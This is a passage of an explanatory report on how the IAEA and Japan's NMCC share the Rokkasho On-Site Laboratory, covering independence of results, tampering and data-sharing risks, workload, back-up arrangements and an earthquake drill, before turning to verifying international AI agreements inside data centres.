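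The Joint Research Centre's laboratories at Karlsruhe and Geel and the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf measured the IAEA's spikes to check them, and NMCC's Tokai laboratory measured one batch. Most plutonium results were within 0.18% of the value calculated from the weighed metal, which met the target for glove-box work, but some differed from that value by more than their stated uncertainty. The differences between laboratories were also consistent across all three batches, possibly because each laboratory used different reference material.

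Proficiency tests are also difficult to organise. Sixteen laboratories signed up for the European comparison, but three did not receive their samples because of problems with transport containers and shipping, and three more withdrew. The organisers extended the deadline by three months and received nine sets of results.

Japan avoids the shipping problem by using inspection samples, which have to be shipped anyway, to compare laboratories' measurements. According to Suzuki, Kuhn and colleagues (2019), in *Effective use of Inspection samples as Intercomparison samples for the quality control*, the IAEA, NMCC and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), which runs the Tokai reprocessing plant, had been doing this for more than 20 years. Inspectors choose two samples from JAEA's plutonium fuel facilities and two from the reprocessing plant, and send them to the safeguards laboratories with the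 other inspection samples. Because each sample is used for both inspection and comparison, the comparison adds no transport or analysis costs. Laboratories from other companies' facilities have since asked to join.

These samples contain the impurities of a real process, which a synthetic solution may lack. However, nobody knows their true composition, so the organisers compare each laboratory's result with the average of all the results. With few participants, one bad result distorts that average. If three laboratories are exactly right and a fourth is 0.4% too high, the average is 0.1% too high. The fourth then appears only 0.3% too high, and the other three appear 0.1% too low. If all four shared the same bias, the comparison would not reveal it.

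## Separate conclusions from shared rooms and instruments

To be independent at Rokkasho, the IAEA must be able to contradict both JNFL and the Japanese state, using results from a laboratory that the state owns and runs. It must also be able to defend those results. If the IAEA reported that a tank held 5% less plutonium than JNFL had declared, Japan could reply that the instrument was faulty, and the IAEA would need its own evidence that the instrument was sound. When the results agree, other countries need reason to believe that nobody arranged the agreement.

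### What the two bodies share

NMCC says that it and the IAEA analyse the samples "independently for their independent conclusions". In its 2008 brochure it made a narrower claim, that the two bodies use the laboratory in a way that lets each reach its own conclusion. Before the laboratory opened, *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* described a plan for NMCC to measure the samples jointly with IAEA staff. These accounts describe different degrees of independence, but they are compatible, because two people can take a measurement together and then disagree about what it means.

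How much independence the IAEA has depends on how far through the analysis the two bodies work together.

| Last thing the two bodies share | Errors that affect both results |
|---|---|
| The vial | Wrong tank, poor mixing, evaporation on the way |
| The portion with the spike added | All of the above, plus errors in weighing and in the amount of spike |
| The instrument's reading | All of the above, plus faults in calibration, hardware and software |
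| The calculated concentration | Every error except a mistake in comparing it with the declaration |

If a vial of spike contains 1.5% less plutonium than its label states, any result based on it will be 1.5% too high. If NMCC and the IAEA both measure the same spiked portion, both results will contain this error, so they will still agree. If the IAEA instead weighs out its own portion and adds a spike from another batch, the two results will differ by 1.5%, which is almost four times their combined uncertainty and large enough to prompt an investigation.

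The two bodies share methods as well as the rooms, shielded cells and main instruments. IAEA and NMCC staff together wrote *Measurement of non-separated U/Pu samples* (Raptis, Duhamel and colleagues, 2013), a study of measuring plutonium without first separating it from uranium. A safeguards subsidy from Japan's science ministry paid for part of the work. If the method had a flaw that its developers overlooked, it would affect both sides' results.

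The IAEA and Japanese analysts have separate employers, and each side evaluates the data for itself. Sample preparation is less clearly separate, because an IAEA analyst either prepares the sample or watches facility staff do it. An observer can notice a swapped vial but not a mislabeled reagent. Ehinger and Johnson say that a joint laboratory has to settle what raw data the IAEA will share with the state, but they do not propose a rule specific to laboratories.

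### An operator who knows the answer first

Ehinger and Johnson's general rule for shared equipment is that neither the operator nor the state should normally receive the IAEA's data until the operator has made its declaration. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, explain that every measurement contains some error and that an operator who knew the inspectors' result could adjust its declaration to exploit that error.

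For example, a tank might hold 10 kg of plutonium at a true concentration of 2.000 g per litre, while the inspectors' densitometer reads 1.970, which is 1.5% low. If JNFL knew this, it could also declare 1.970. The figures would match, but 150 g of plutonium would be unrecorded, and someone could remove it later in the process.

Without that knowledge, the same false declaration would be risky. The inspectors' reading could just as easily have been 1.5% high, at 2.030. The declaration would then be 3% below it, or about three times the combined uncertainty, and the inspectors would investigate. Even with that knowledge, the operator would need 54 such tanks to accumulate 8 kg. Its declarations would also be lower than the inspectors' results on average, which might eventually reveal the scheme.

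Under the rule, inspectors can have a densitometer result in about an hour, but they cannot discuss it with JNFL until JNFL has declared its own. If JNFL takes two days, it may be too late to ask for another sample. Ehinger and Johnson therefore want the operator's measurement and reporting system to be as fast as possible.

For instruments that run unattended, software can enforce the rule by withholding data from the operator and the state for a set time. Tolk and Zendel add that the IAEA should treat any data that leaves a sealed enclosure unencrypted as already shared. Neither measure helps much when an NMCC analyst is at the instrument and can read the screen.

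The rule also covers only the IAEA's data. NMCC has its own results, often for the same solution, and JNFL could exploit those almost as well. NMCC has a reason to keep them confidential, because it uses them to check JNFL's declarations, but the IAEA still depends on NMCC to do so. JNFL's staff and contractors also enter the laboratory to maintain shared equipment, so even a printout left on a bench could reveal results to them.

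### A state that helps its operator

A national inspectorate mainly has to worry about cheating by the operator, but the IAEA also has to consider that the state might cheat with the operator's help. Ehinger and Johnson want assurance that the state cannot combine its knowledge of the shared systems with the operator's knowledge to defeat safeguards or obstruct the investigation of a discrepancy.

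Tolk, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and Zendel of the IAEA write that the agency must treat a partner in joint use as a potential adversary unless the IAEA's Director General orders otherwise. They report that partners often find this frustrating and ask why the IAEA does not trust them. They answer that this trust would often let the partner alter the equipment or the data, and then nobody could call the IAEA's conclusion independent.

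They assume an adversary with the resources of a state. It knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, and can probably obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on. It can make exact counterfeits of enclosures it damages while tampering, and may know of undisclosed flaws in an operating system. It also has plenty of time and complete physical access to everything outside the sealed enclosures.

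That assumption is deliberately pessimistic for most safeguards equipment, but much of it is true at the On-Site Laboratory, because NMCC helped to design, install and license the laboratory and its technicians work with the instruments every day. The IAEA therefore cannot rely on the state's ignorance, though this is no evidence that NMCC has ever misused its position.

The IAEA cannot hide a broken instrument from NMCC. Tolk and Zendel warn that an adversary who knows when equipment has failed may take advantage of it. Suppose the mass spectrometers are out of service for two weeks and the inspectors have only the densitometer for measuring plutonium in spent fuel. A 1.5% falsification would be 3.8 times the combined uncertainty with isotope dilution mass spectrometry, but only 1.5 times with the densitometer. If NMCC told JNFL about the breakdown, JNFL would know when to cheat. The IAEA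 could reduce this risk by keeping part of each sample and measuring it after the repair.

NMCC's president notes in its 2026 brochure that the IAEA has concluded every year since 2003 that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Those conclusions may well be right, but they partly depend on measurements made at the laboratory, so citing them as proof of its independence would be circular.

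### Altered instruments and software

A change to an instrument's software could falsify many results at once. One extra line of code could, for instance, add 2% to every plutonium reading above a certain level, even if the samples, the chemistry and the analysts' work were all faultless.

Inspectors have several ways to protect shared equipment. Ehinger and Johnson list these for the plant as a whole:

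- sealed enclosures that show signs of tampering, along with cameras and sensors for motion, heat or radiation
- passwords, encryption and digital signatures
- portable testers that reveal whether someone has interfered with a cable
- comparison of related readings, for example from neighbouring tanks
- sealed standards and radiation sources with known properties
- random samples and visits at short notice

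Tolk and Zendel describe stricter rules for equipment that the IAEA shares anywhere in the world. The equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals, and the partner cannot open it unless the IAEA is present. The IAEA must approve and install every software update. Before sharing begins, the system must be checked for weaknesses in the setup the partners will use, in addition to the tests that all IAEA equipment undergoes.

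A digital signature shows whether data has been changed since it was signed. A device inside a sealed enclosure uses a secret key to calculate a code from each reading. If anyone later changes a digit, the code no longer matches. But the signature protects a reading only after the device has signed it. If someone puts shielding in front of a radiation detector, or dilutes a solution before an analyst measures it, the device will sign an incorrect reading.

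Seals are also poorly suited to a laboratory. A camera in a corridor can stay locked in its box for months, but analysts have to load samples into a mass spectrometer, clean it and adjust it. If NMCC uses the instrument when no IAEA analyst is there, the IAEA cannot seal the whole machine. It could seal the computer or the electronics, but it would still need to know that the rest of the instrument was working properly.

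Standards work better here. An IAEA analyst can bring a sealed solution of known concentration and measure it before and after the inspection samples. Software that added 2% to every result would also add 2% to the standard's result. A more elaborate program might detect the standard by its unusual composition and leave its result unchanged, so the best standard resembles an ordinary plant sample and has a concentration known only to the IAEA.

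Tolk and Zendel mention that people often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's data or equipment. They write that the only valid answer is "I don't know" where the protections are inadequate.

### Relying on the other body's work

The IAEA could lose some of its independence even if Japan is honest. Its safeguards agreements require it to make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication. NMCC has a permanent staff at Rokkasho, while the IAEA's analysts divide their time between the laboratory and other sites. The IAEA could easily accept an NMCC calibration, then an NMCC preparation, and eventually an NMCC result. The IAEA's request for better analysis, which NMCC reported to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, suggests that the quality of NMCC's work already matters to the IAEA.

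Agreement between the two bodies can also be misleading. NMCC's *Others*, a page on its international work, lists a "three-comparison" of chemical analyses as part of its cooperation with the IAEA, presumably a comparison of the operator's, NMCC's and the IAEA's results. With three independent laboratories, such a comparison can show how much error each one contributes. Let O, N and I be the random errors of the operator, NMCC and the IAEA, and let V stand for variance, the square of the standard deviation. Then

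V(O − N) = V(O) + V(N)

V(O − I) = V(O) + V(I)

V(N − I) = V(N) + V(I)

Adding the first two equations, subtracting the third and halving the result gives

V(O) = ½[V(O − N) + V(O − I) − V(N − I)]

The inspectors can calculate every term on the right from the differences between reported results. But suppose NMCC and the IAEA also share an error S, perhaps because they use the same spike or calibration. S appears in both comparisons with the operator but cancels in the comparison between the two inspectorates. The formula then gives V(O) + V(S), so the inspectors' shared error is counted as the operator's.

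If O, N, I and S each have a standard deviation of 0.2%, the operator's error appears to be 0.28% when it is really 0.2%. NMCC and the IAEA each appear to have an error of 0.2% when it is really 0.28%, so the operator's laboratory looks less accurate than theirs although it is more accurate. An inspector who then allowed for larger errors by the operator would make it easier for the operator to hide a theft.

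Other inspection equipment depends on the laboratory. Inspectors estimate the plutonium left in the metal remains of fuel rods and in vitrified waste by counting neutrons, which come mainly from curium-244. They convert the count to plutonium using the plutonium-to-curium ratio that the laboratory measures in dissolved fuel. If that ratio is 5% too high, so is the plutonium estimate. Comparing the readings of two such instruments would not reveal the error if both used the same ratio.

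Proficiency tests, in which IAEA and NMCC staff have both taken part, can reveal errors that the two bodies share. Another option is to send some samples to Seibersdorf. Shipping 350 samples a year would be impractical, but shipping 12 might be feasible. If someone had falsified 10% of the laboratory's results and the IAEA chose the 12 at random, the chance of including at least one false result would be

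1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

If every on-site result were wrong by 2%, reanalysing a few samples at Seibersdorf would be enough to reveal the error. The check works only if an IAEA analyst takes and prepares the portion to be shipped. It also tests only the work done in the on-site laboratory. If the vial contained the wrong solution when it arrived there, Seibersdorf would confirm the wrong answer.

Raptis and colleagues compared the On-Site Laboratory with Seibersdorf using synthetic mixtures, so their work shows that the two laboratories' instruments can produce results that agree, but not that a particular inspection result is genuine.

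### Which protections the laboratory has

Only some of these protections are documented practice at the laboratory. Ehinger and Johnson prescribe others for joint laboratories, or describe them for shared equipment elsewhere in the plant.

| Risk | Documented at the laboratory | Prescribed for a joint laboratory | Documented or prescribed for shared equipment generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator learns the result first | | Secure reporting; agreed limits on sharing data with the state | Declaration first; delayed access; encryption |
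| State helps the operator | Tracking of vials | Unbroken custody of samples and analyses | Vulnerability tests; random samples at short notice |
| Someone alters an instrument or its software | Joint acceptance tests in 2004 | Control of all measurement systems and software | Seals; sealed standards; software updates by the IAEA only |
| One body relies on the other | Separate analysis, according to NMCC; proficiency tests; method comparison with Seibersdorf | Procedures that let each party reach its own result | Separate approval of each sharing arrangement |

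The laboratory probably uses more of these protections than the table shows. Inspectors have good reason not to publish where they put their seals or how often they run a secret standard. But outsiders have to take much of the laboratory's independence on trust, particularly the control of its software.

### Anonymous samples and a laboratory with one customer

Samples at Seibersdorf are anonymous, which is not possible at Rokkasho. A Seibersdorf analyst who wanted to help or harm a particular state would not know which sample to alter. Anonymity also protects against unintentional bias. An analyst who expects 2.00 and gets 1.97 may otherwise repeat the measurement until the result looks right.

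Removing the labels also makes it easier to use outside laboratories. In 2012 the IAEA was working with a network of 18 of them in nine member states, in addition to its own.

Every sample at the On-Site Laboratory comes from one plant, so the analysts always know the country and the company. The IAEA could still conceal which tank a sample came from and what value JNFL had declared. Concealing the tank would work only partly, because measurements easily distinguish concentrated plutonium nitrate from dissolved spent fuel, and the mixture of isotopes may identify the batch. Concealing the declared value is more practical and more useful, because an analyst who does not know the expected result cannot bias the measurement towards it.

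One advantage of serving a single plant is that analysts who see the same few types of solution every week learn what is normal and may notice an impurity that someone unfamiliar with them would miss. But NMCC's long-serving staff have most of that experience.

### The verdict of 2009

Ehinger had worked on safeguards at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and Johnson was a consultant. Their report praised the On-Site Laboratory and listed these benefits:

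| For the inspectors | For the operator |
|---|---|
| Better control of samples and less chance of tampering | Less work preparing the inspectors' samples |
| Quick results, as good as Seibersdorf's | Much less shipping paperwork |
| Larger portions to analyse than the dried samples sent to Austria | Less responsibility for handling samples and less chance of an accident |
| Waste can return to the plant's process | |
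| Lower shipping costs | |

Nearly all of these benefits come from the laboratory's location, so a laboratory inside the plant that the IAEA owned and ran alone would have them too. Sharing with NMCC mainly saves money and space. Ehinger and Johnson warn that building and operating costs can be high, and that the parties should agree early on who does what.

The report is much less positive about shared equipment in the rest of the plant. Of the 18 equipment systems it describes, the IAEA and the state share 12, they share another five with the operator, and only one, a portable set for checking uranium product, is not for joint use. Most of the systems originally had few or no features for authenticating data, and adding them later raised the cost significantly. According to the report, earlier consultation and proper vulnerability tests would have avoided this.

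The costs of sharing could outweigh the savings, as with an instrument for measuring plutonium in waste drums. JNFL owned it, and the inspectorates planned to share it. Fujimaki still included it in the inspection system in 2006, but the inspectorates later dropped the plan because they could not justify the cost of authentication. They now use their own gamma-ray detector to check randomly chosen drums. Each measurement takes about 15 minutes, and Ehinger and Johnson expected the detector to find less than a gram of plutonium.

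Based on this experience, they strongly recommended that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent measuring and monitoring systems wherever possible. In hindsight, they thought it might have been cheaper and more practical for the IAEA to own and control the equipment.

They give two versions of the LASCAR forum's advice on this question. In one passage, the forum prefers independent equipment and accepts sharing when money or space is short. In another, it recommends joint use, preferably of the operator's own systems, to save money and space. Fujimaki's account supports the first version. He writes that the forum wanted inspectors to install their own instruments and, where that was impossible, to split the signal from the operator's instrument close to the detector. Rokkasho therefore seems to have ended up with more sharing than the forum wanted.

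Ehinger and Johnson also accept that a plant's physical limits will always force the parties to share some systems. A simple calculation shows why the best choice differs from one instrument to another. Let C be the price of an instrument, A the cost of authenticating a shared one and S the cost of making room for a second. If the IAEA splits the price with one partner and pays for authentication itself, sharing costs it C/2 + A, while its own instrument costs C + S. Sharing is cheaper when

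A < C/2 + S

A portable detector for waste drums needs little extra room, so S is close to zero and the IAEA should buy its own unless authentication costs less than half the price. A second set of shielded cells would need thick walls, filtered air and connections to the plant's drains, so S is very large. The case for sharing is therefore much stronger for the laboratory's cells than for many instruments elsewhere in the plant. It is also weaker for the smaller instruments inside the laboratory. The IAEA could keep its own balance and spikes in a shared room, which would remove several errors the two bodies might otherwise share.

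Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* that the IAEA's budget has not grown in proportion to the increasing number of facilities it has to inspect. They suggest sharing equipment first where the operator's data are not sensitive, such as cranes that record the weight of spent fuel when moving it for burial.

### Checking the operator's laboratory and working together

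The IAEA also needs to understand JNFL's own laboratory, which produces the figures in the declarations. JNFL, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities have jointly reviewed its work several times since 2012. *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes the procedure. The reviewers check whether JNFL has made the improvements it promised, read its quality-control documents and watch demonstrations of the work. They then examine its performance in its own data or in comparisons with other laboratories. Specialists from all the organisations and JNFL's analysts discuss problems, and the specialists make recommendations.

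These reviews make it harder for JNFL to hide a loss by exaggerating its measurement errors. If JNFL adopts the methods that the inspectors recommend, its results should improve, but a flaw in those methods would affect both sides, and comparing their results would not reveal it. Duhamel of the IAEA and Hara of NMCC also co-wrote this review, the study with Raptis and the report on proficiency tests by Duhamel and colleagues. Few people know this work well, so some overlap among specialists is hard to avoid, but it makes tests by complete outsiders more valuable.

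Johnson returned to the subject in 2016 with Iwamoto and other co-authors from JNFL, the IAEA and NMCC. *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL* concludes that the parties could not have agreed on safeguards at Rokkasho without close collaboration. All the organisations represented had an interest in presenting the project as a success, but the conclusion is plausible. It is also consistent with the 2009 advice, because inspectors who need the operator's help to fit a detector to a pipe can still keep the detector's readings to themselves.

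Japan and the IAEA have continued to share equipment at the fuel plant that JNFL is building next door. This plant will turn Rokkasho's mixed uranium and plutonium oxide into reactor fuel, up to 130 tonnes a year. According to *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, the IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office (part of the Nuclear Regulation Authority) and JNFL will each own and maintain some of the safeguards equipment. The plan includes more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras, much of it for joint use.

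The parties followed the advice to start early. The IAEA set up its project in 2005, and a joint technical committee followed in early 2006, more than four years before construction began. The IAEA takes part in every step for shared equipment, from setting requirements to maintenance, and the committee must approve each stage before the next one starts. The IAEA now tells designers of reprocessing plants that early planning makes it easier to consider joint use, so it has not made the 2009 preference for separate systems a general rule.

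One of the systems at the fuel plant will measure the plutonium that remains in glove boxes. JNFL owns the system, which Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States is developing under contract. The IAEA has to find a way to split the signals securely and authenticate its copy. Finch and colleagues describe a device with a similar function, which sits as close as possible to the operator's sensor and sends inspectors an exact, authenticated copy of the data. It has undergone field trials at Springfields, a nuclear fuel site in England. Such a device protects the copy, but inspectors still have to make sure that nobody has tampered with the sensor.

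The IAEA also borrows people: in January 2024 an expert who had worked on the fuel plant at JNFL joined its team, at no cost to the agency. He reviews technical documents and drawings and helps the two sides understand each other. JNFL had also provided an expert for the reprocessing plant, which Ehinger and Johnson considered a significant contribution. But the IAEA is designing equipment to detect cheating by his former employer, so it has good reason to keep some details from the fuel plant expert, such as its secret keys and the weaknesses it finds in its own systems.

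## 2008 to 2026: few samples, an unfinished plant and a back-up plan

The On-Site Laboratory has been open for almost 22 years but has never served a plant running at full capacity. In October 2012 it was receiving about 80 samples a year, according to the IAEA, less than a quarter of the 350 planned for full operation. The IAEA does not appear to have published an annual total since then. *A rapid determination of high concentration Pu in safeguards samples*, a study by IAEA and NMCC staff (Kim, Bosko and Nakazawa), used 256 plutonium-rich samples collected at Rokkasho between 2010 and 2017, an average of 32 a year. The laboratory's total was presumably higher, because the study left out dissolved spent fuel and other dilute solutions.

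### Samples from an idle plant

JNFL had reprocessed 331 tonnes of fuel in tests by January 2008 and only 425 tonnes by the end of the test programme, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026). At full capacity, the plant would reprocess that much in a little over six months. The furnaces that turn liquid waste into glass could not handle impurities, and JNFL had to redesign them. It finished testing the rebuilt furnaces in 2013, the same year Japan introduced stricter safety rules for such plants. More than a decade later, the plant was still idle. JNFL reprocessed no fuel between April and July 2024, according to Aomori Prefecture (2024).

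Inspectors kept sending samples during these years because the tanks still held plutonium. They have to verify plutonium standing in tanks as well as plutonium moving through the process.

In May 2026 the official completion date was still the end of March 2027. JNFL had already postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), and Aomori's governor expected another delay. In July an official of the national energy agency told him a further delay was possible, the Saitama Shimbun (2026) reported.

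Completion alone would not bring the laboratory much extra work. JNFL defines completion as the regulator's final confirmation of the plant, and the start of operation as the day the plant begins shearing new fuel (quoted in Friends of the Earth Japan, 2026). Some samples could come earlier, because JNFL wants to start processing leftover solutions and liquid waste before completion. In July 2026 it was still discussing the timing with the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

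JNFL's provisional plan suggests how quickly the workload might grow. Suppose the laboratory receives 80 samples a year when the plant reprocesses no fuel, and the number rises linearly to 350 when it reprocesses 800 tonnes. Each tonne of fuel then adds about 0.34 samples. The tonnages below are JNFL's, as reported by the World Nuclear Association.

| Fiscal year, starting in April | Fuel (tonnes) | Samples (rough estimate) |
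|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 70 | 105 |
| 2028 | 170 | 135 |
| 2029 | 90 | 110 |
| 2030 | 400 | 215 |
| 2032 at the earliest | 800 | 350 |

Under this plan, the laboratory would not have a full workload until more than 27 years after it opened. The workload would also be uneven. In JNFL's half-yearly figures, the plant would reprocess nothing from April to September 2029 and 90 tonnes in the following six months.

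The plant's first year of operation matters to inspectors even though its planned workload is light. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) puts the plutonium from the first 70 tonnes of spent fuel at 0.6 tonnes, which is 75 significant quantities.

### What low use reveals about full load

The laboratory's results so far are good evidence of its accuracy, because a mass spectrometer measures a sample about as well with nine others waiting as with one, provided that the waiting samples do not evaporate.

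A load of 80 samples a year is poor evidence of the laboratory's speed. Inspectors planned to check the stock in the process about every ten days, or some 36 times a year. If all the samples came from these checks, 80 a year would mean about two per check and 350 would mean about ten. If the analysts can finish two samples a day by isotope dilution, they would need one day per check at 80 samples a year, leaving more than a week to spare before the next batch. At 350 a year they would need five days, and a fault that delayed them by another five would leave them still working on one batch when the next arrived.

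The tests with spent fuel came closest to real conditions. JNFL reprocessed the first 331 tonnes in roughly two years, about a fifth of the full annual rate, although the plant may have run faster within each of the four test runs. Many of the people who handled those samples may no longer be there when the plant starts up. Of the 45 technicians NMCC listed in 2022, ten had less than ten years' experience and so cannot have taken part. Proficiency tests help analysts keep up their skills but do not recreate the pressure of analysing a full batch to a deadline.

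When the Nuclear Regulation Authority inspected the laboratory in late 2019, it defined "in operation" as being able to use nuclear material under its licence. Official descriptions that use the term therefore don't show how busy the laboratory is. The inspection found no breaches of the safety rules.

### If the densitometer breaks down

The laboratory relies on X-ray densitometry to measure large numbers of samples quickly. If the instrument failed suddenly, analysts would have to measure all of its samples by isotope dilution, which is slow because it requires chemically separating uranium from plutonium. Kim and colleagues warn that the analysts might then miss the deadlines for verifying the plant's stock.

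Without that separation, the mass spectrometer cannot distinguish plutonium-238 from uranium-238, or plutonium-241 from americium-241, which forms as plutonium-241 decays. In a solution with equal amounts of uranium and plutonium, where plutonium-238 makes up 1% of the plutonium, the signal at mass 238 would be about a hundred times too large.

Kim and colleagues avoid the chemical separation by measuring plutonium-238 and plutonium-241 with a gamma-ray detector. Radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the detector can distinguish plutonium-238 from uranium-238, and plutonium-241 from americium-241. The mass spectrometer measures the remaining isotopes, plutonium-239, 240 and 242, which uranium and americium do not obscure. Analysts then combine the two sets of ratios.

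Let R₂₃₈ be the number of plutonium-238 atoms for each atom of plutonium-239, and define the other ratios in the same way. Isotope dilution gives n₂₃₉, the amount of plutonium-239 in the sample, and the total is

n = n₂₃₉ × (1 + R₂₃₈ + R₂₄₀ + R₂₄₁ + R₂₄₂)

R₂₃₈ and R₂₄₁ come from the gamma rays, and R₂₄₀ and R₂₄₂ from the mass spectrometer. For example, the sum in brackets might be

1 + 0.02 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 1.65

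Gamma-ray measurements are generally less precise than mass spectrometry, but here they contribute only 0.17 of the 1.65. If both gamma-ray ratios were 1% too high, the total would be 0.1% too high.

Leaving out the americium correction would be worse. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so nearly 5% of it turns into americium in a year. If the mass spectrometer detected both elements equally well and analysts counted the americium as plutonium, the total in this example would be about 0.4% too high after one year and 2% too high after five. This matters in practice at a plant where solutions have stood in tanks for years.

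The study covered 182 samples of pure plutonium and 74 of mixed uranium and plutonium, with one to two parts uranium per part plutonium. Compared with ordinary isotope dilution, the combined method had a bias of no more than 0.15% for the pure samples and 0.10% for the mixed ones. The IAEA's target uncertainty for the densitometer on plutonium solutions is 0.42%, so the combined method may well be more accurate than the densitometer it replaces. However, the comparison would not reveal an error in the spike or the weighing, because the combined method and ordinary isotope dilution both depend on them.

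The combined method is quicker than ordinary isotope dilution but probably slower than the densitometer, because analysts still have to add a spike, load a filament, run the mass spectrometer and count gamma rays.

The combined method also does not work for dissolved spent fuel, so samples from the start of the process would still need full chemical separation. Dissolved fuel contains about 100 parts uranium per part plutonium, far outside the range in the study, and its fission products emit so much gamma radiation that they would mask the plutonium's. If the densitometer were out of service at full load, analysts could use the combined method for the concentrated solutions late in the process and keep their separation columns for the dissolved fuel. Neither method would be possible if the mass spectrometers broke down.

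### If the whole laboratory is lost

A fire, contamination or a suspended licence could close every room at once. Kikuchi and colleagues say that safeguards analysis must remain available while the plant is running, and that there would be too many samples to ship.

The second claim depends on how busy the plant is. In an eight-week closure, inspectors would have about 54 samples to ship if the plant ran at full load, but only about 12 at the 2012 rate. Twelve might be manageable, but someone would still have to dilute, spike and dry the most radioactive ones in a shielded cell before they could travel. With the On-Site Laboratory closed, the obvious cells to use would be JNFL's, so the inspectors would still depend on the company's laboratory.

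JNFL decided to work with the IAEA and the Japan Safeguards Office so that safeguards analysis could take place in JNFL's own laboratory at the plant. This would keep results timely, but JNFL had designed the laboratory to control the process and keep its accounts. Kikuchi and colleagues write that it would be difficult to authenticate the samples and the analytical procedures.

The first arises because each vial would arrive at a station belonging to the company under inspection. Inspectors would have to be there when it arrived, then stay with it or keep it under seal until the analysis was finished.

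The analytical procedures are harder to authenticate. Suppose a JNFL instrument reads 2% low, by accident or on purpose. The On-Site Laboratory would normally expose the error, because its result would be 2% higher than the declaration. If inspectors used the same JNFL instrument, their result would also be 2% low and would match the declaration. To find the error, they would need to bring their own standards and spikes and measure a standard each time they used the instrument.

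The inspectors would also have to keep JNFL from learning their results too early. Because they would be working in a room full of JNFL's analysts, the safest course would be for the company to submit its declaration before the inspectors began measuring.

Inspectors could limit the damage from a false result by spiking a portion of each sample themselves, drying it and keeping it under seal. Analysts could measure it weeks later at Seibersdorf or in the reopened On-Site Laboratory. They would detect a falsification late, but JNFL would know in advance that they could detect it.

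Another weakness of the back-up is that both laboratories are in the same building. JNFL's laboratory could replace the inspectors' after a local fire or spill, but an earthquake that damaged the building might close both. JNFL also controls services that the On-Site Laboratory needs, so a dishonest operator could cause a breakdown and force the inspectors to move. It would have a reason to do so if analysis in the company's laboratory were easier to falsify. The IAEA would therefore want the emergency procedures to be nearly as secure as the normal ones, even if it expected to use them for only a few weeks.

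In 2023 the parties were still working on these problems. No published account since then reports a trial run or an agreed procedure, although the parties may have made progress without announcing it.

### If the ventilation stops

The inspectors' laboratory would also have to stop work in most circumstances if JNFL's shared ventilation failed. NMCC has a plan for preventing the spread of contamination if the plant's ventilation or other equipment shuts down. The plan was approved in April 2019 and was among the documents that the Nuclear Regulation Authority examined that year.

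Even a short stoppage could spoil samples. According to ASTM International, solution left in a vial can evaporate at up to 0.2% an hour, so a sample could be 1.6% more concentrated after eight hours. That error is larger than the densitometer's target uncertainty for plutonium in spent fuel. Inspectors would probably have to discard any sample waiting to be measured and draw another, if the solution was still in the tank.

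### The earthquake drill of November 2025

On 11 November 2025 NMCC rehearsed a much more serious failure. In the scenario it reported to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an earthquake measuring "lower 6" on Japan's intensity scale, which runs up to 7, struck Rokkasho while analysts were working on inspection samples. It damaged the exhaust filters of a medium-activity glove box, and radioactive material escaped from the building. Liquid leaked inside the controlled area, someone was injured, and JNFL had an emergency of its own at the same time.

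Staff had 15 minutes to notify the authorities at each stage. They sent the first alert 11 minutes after deciding that the event required one, and the notice of a more serious emergency seven minutes after deciding that it was needed. They opened a video link to JNFL's emergency centre and sent two people there. They carried the injured person to a point where JNFL's staff took over. The drill and the discussion afterwards lasted two and a half hours.

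NMCC found two faults:

- Reinforcements arrived at the scene without protective equipment, although the staff already there were wearing it. The emergency headquarters had not told them what to wear, and they had not asked.
- Staff were slow to tell the regulator's emergency centre that the exhaust monitor was detecting more radioactive dust. The procedures did not make clear that they had to report it at once, and they hesitated to interrupt another operator who was speaking.

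NMCC decided to retrain its staff on protective equipment, add the duty to report monitor readings to its procedures and look for a way to interrupt a conversation with urgent news. The second fault suggests that an accident at the laboratory might get less attention if a larger one happened at the plant at the same time.

The drill tested whether people could stop a release, help a casualty and keep the authorities informed. Its eight exercises did not include securing the inspection samples, checking whether anyone had touched them during the evacuation, or moving the analysis to JNFL's laboratory.

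## 2023 to 2026: examining AI data and models inside the host's data centre

If the On-Site Laboratory closed, inspectors could still dry a few samples and send them to Austria, but the host of an artificial intelligence (AI) inspection may refuse to let any evidence leave the building. The best evidence of how a company or state has used its computers consists largely of trade secrets and customers' data. Since 2023, researchers have been working out how outsiders could examine AI data and models inside the host's data centre and take away only a short answer.

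### What an AI inspector would need to see

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of text or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. The developer then uses the finished weights to answer customers' requests.

Suppose two rival states agree not to train models above a certain size, and to release powerful models only after they pass safety tests. An inspector would want to see the training data, the code, the copies of the weights saved during training, and a log of requests and answers. The host has good reasons to refuse, because anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the data and code would help a rival build its own.

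Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into checking that the host's declared work happened as described and followed the rules, and checking that the host did no significant undeclared work. Nuclear inspectors have much the same two tasks, and early writers on AI treaties borrowed from nuclear inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests checking a data centre's layout for secret rooms, as the IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes visits in which inspectors examine the records of large training runs, and cites the IAEA's tamper-evident seals as a precedent. However, inspectors who read the full record of a training run would see the information the host wants to keep secret.

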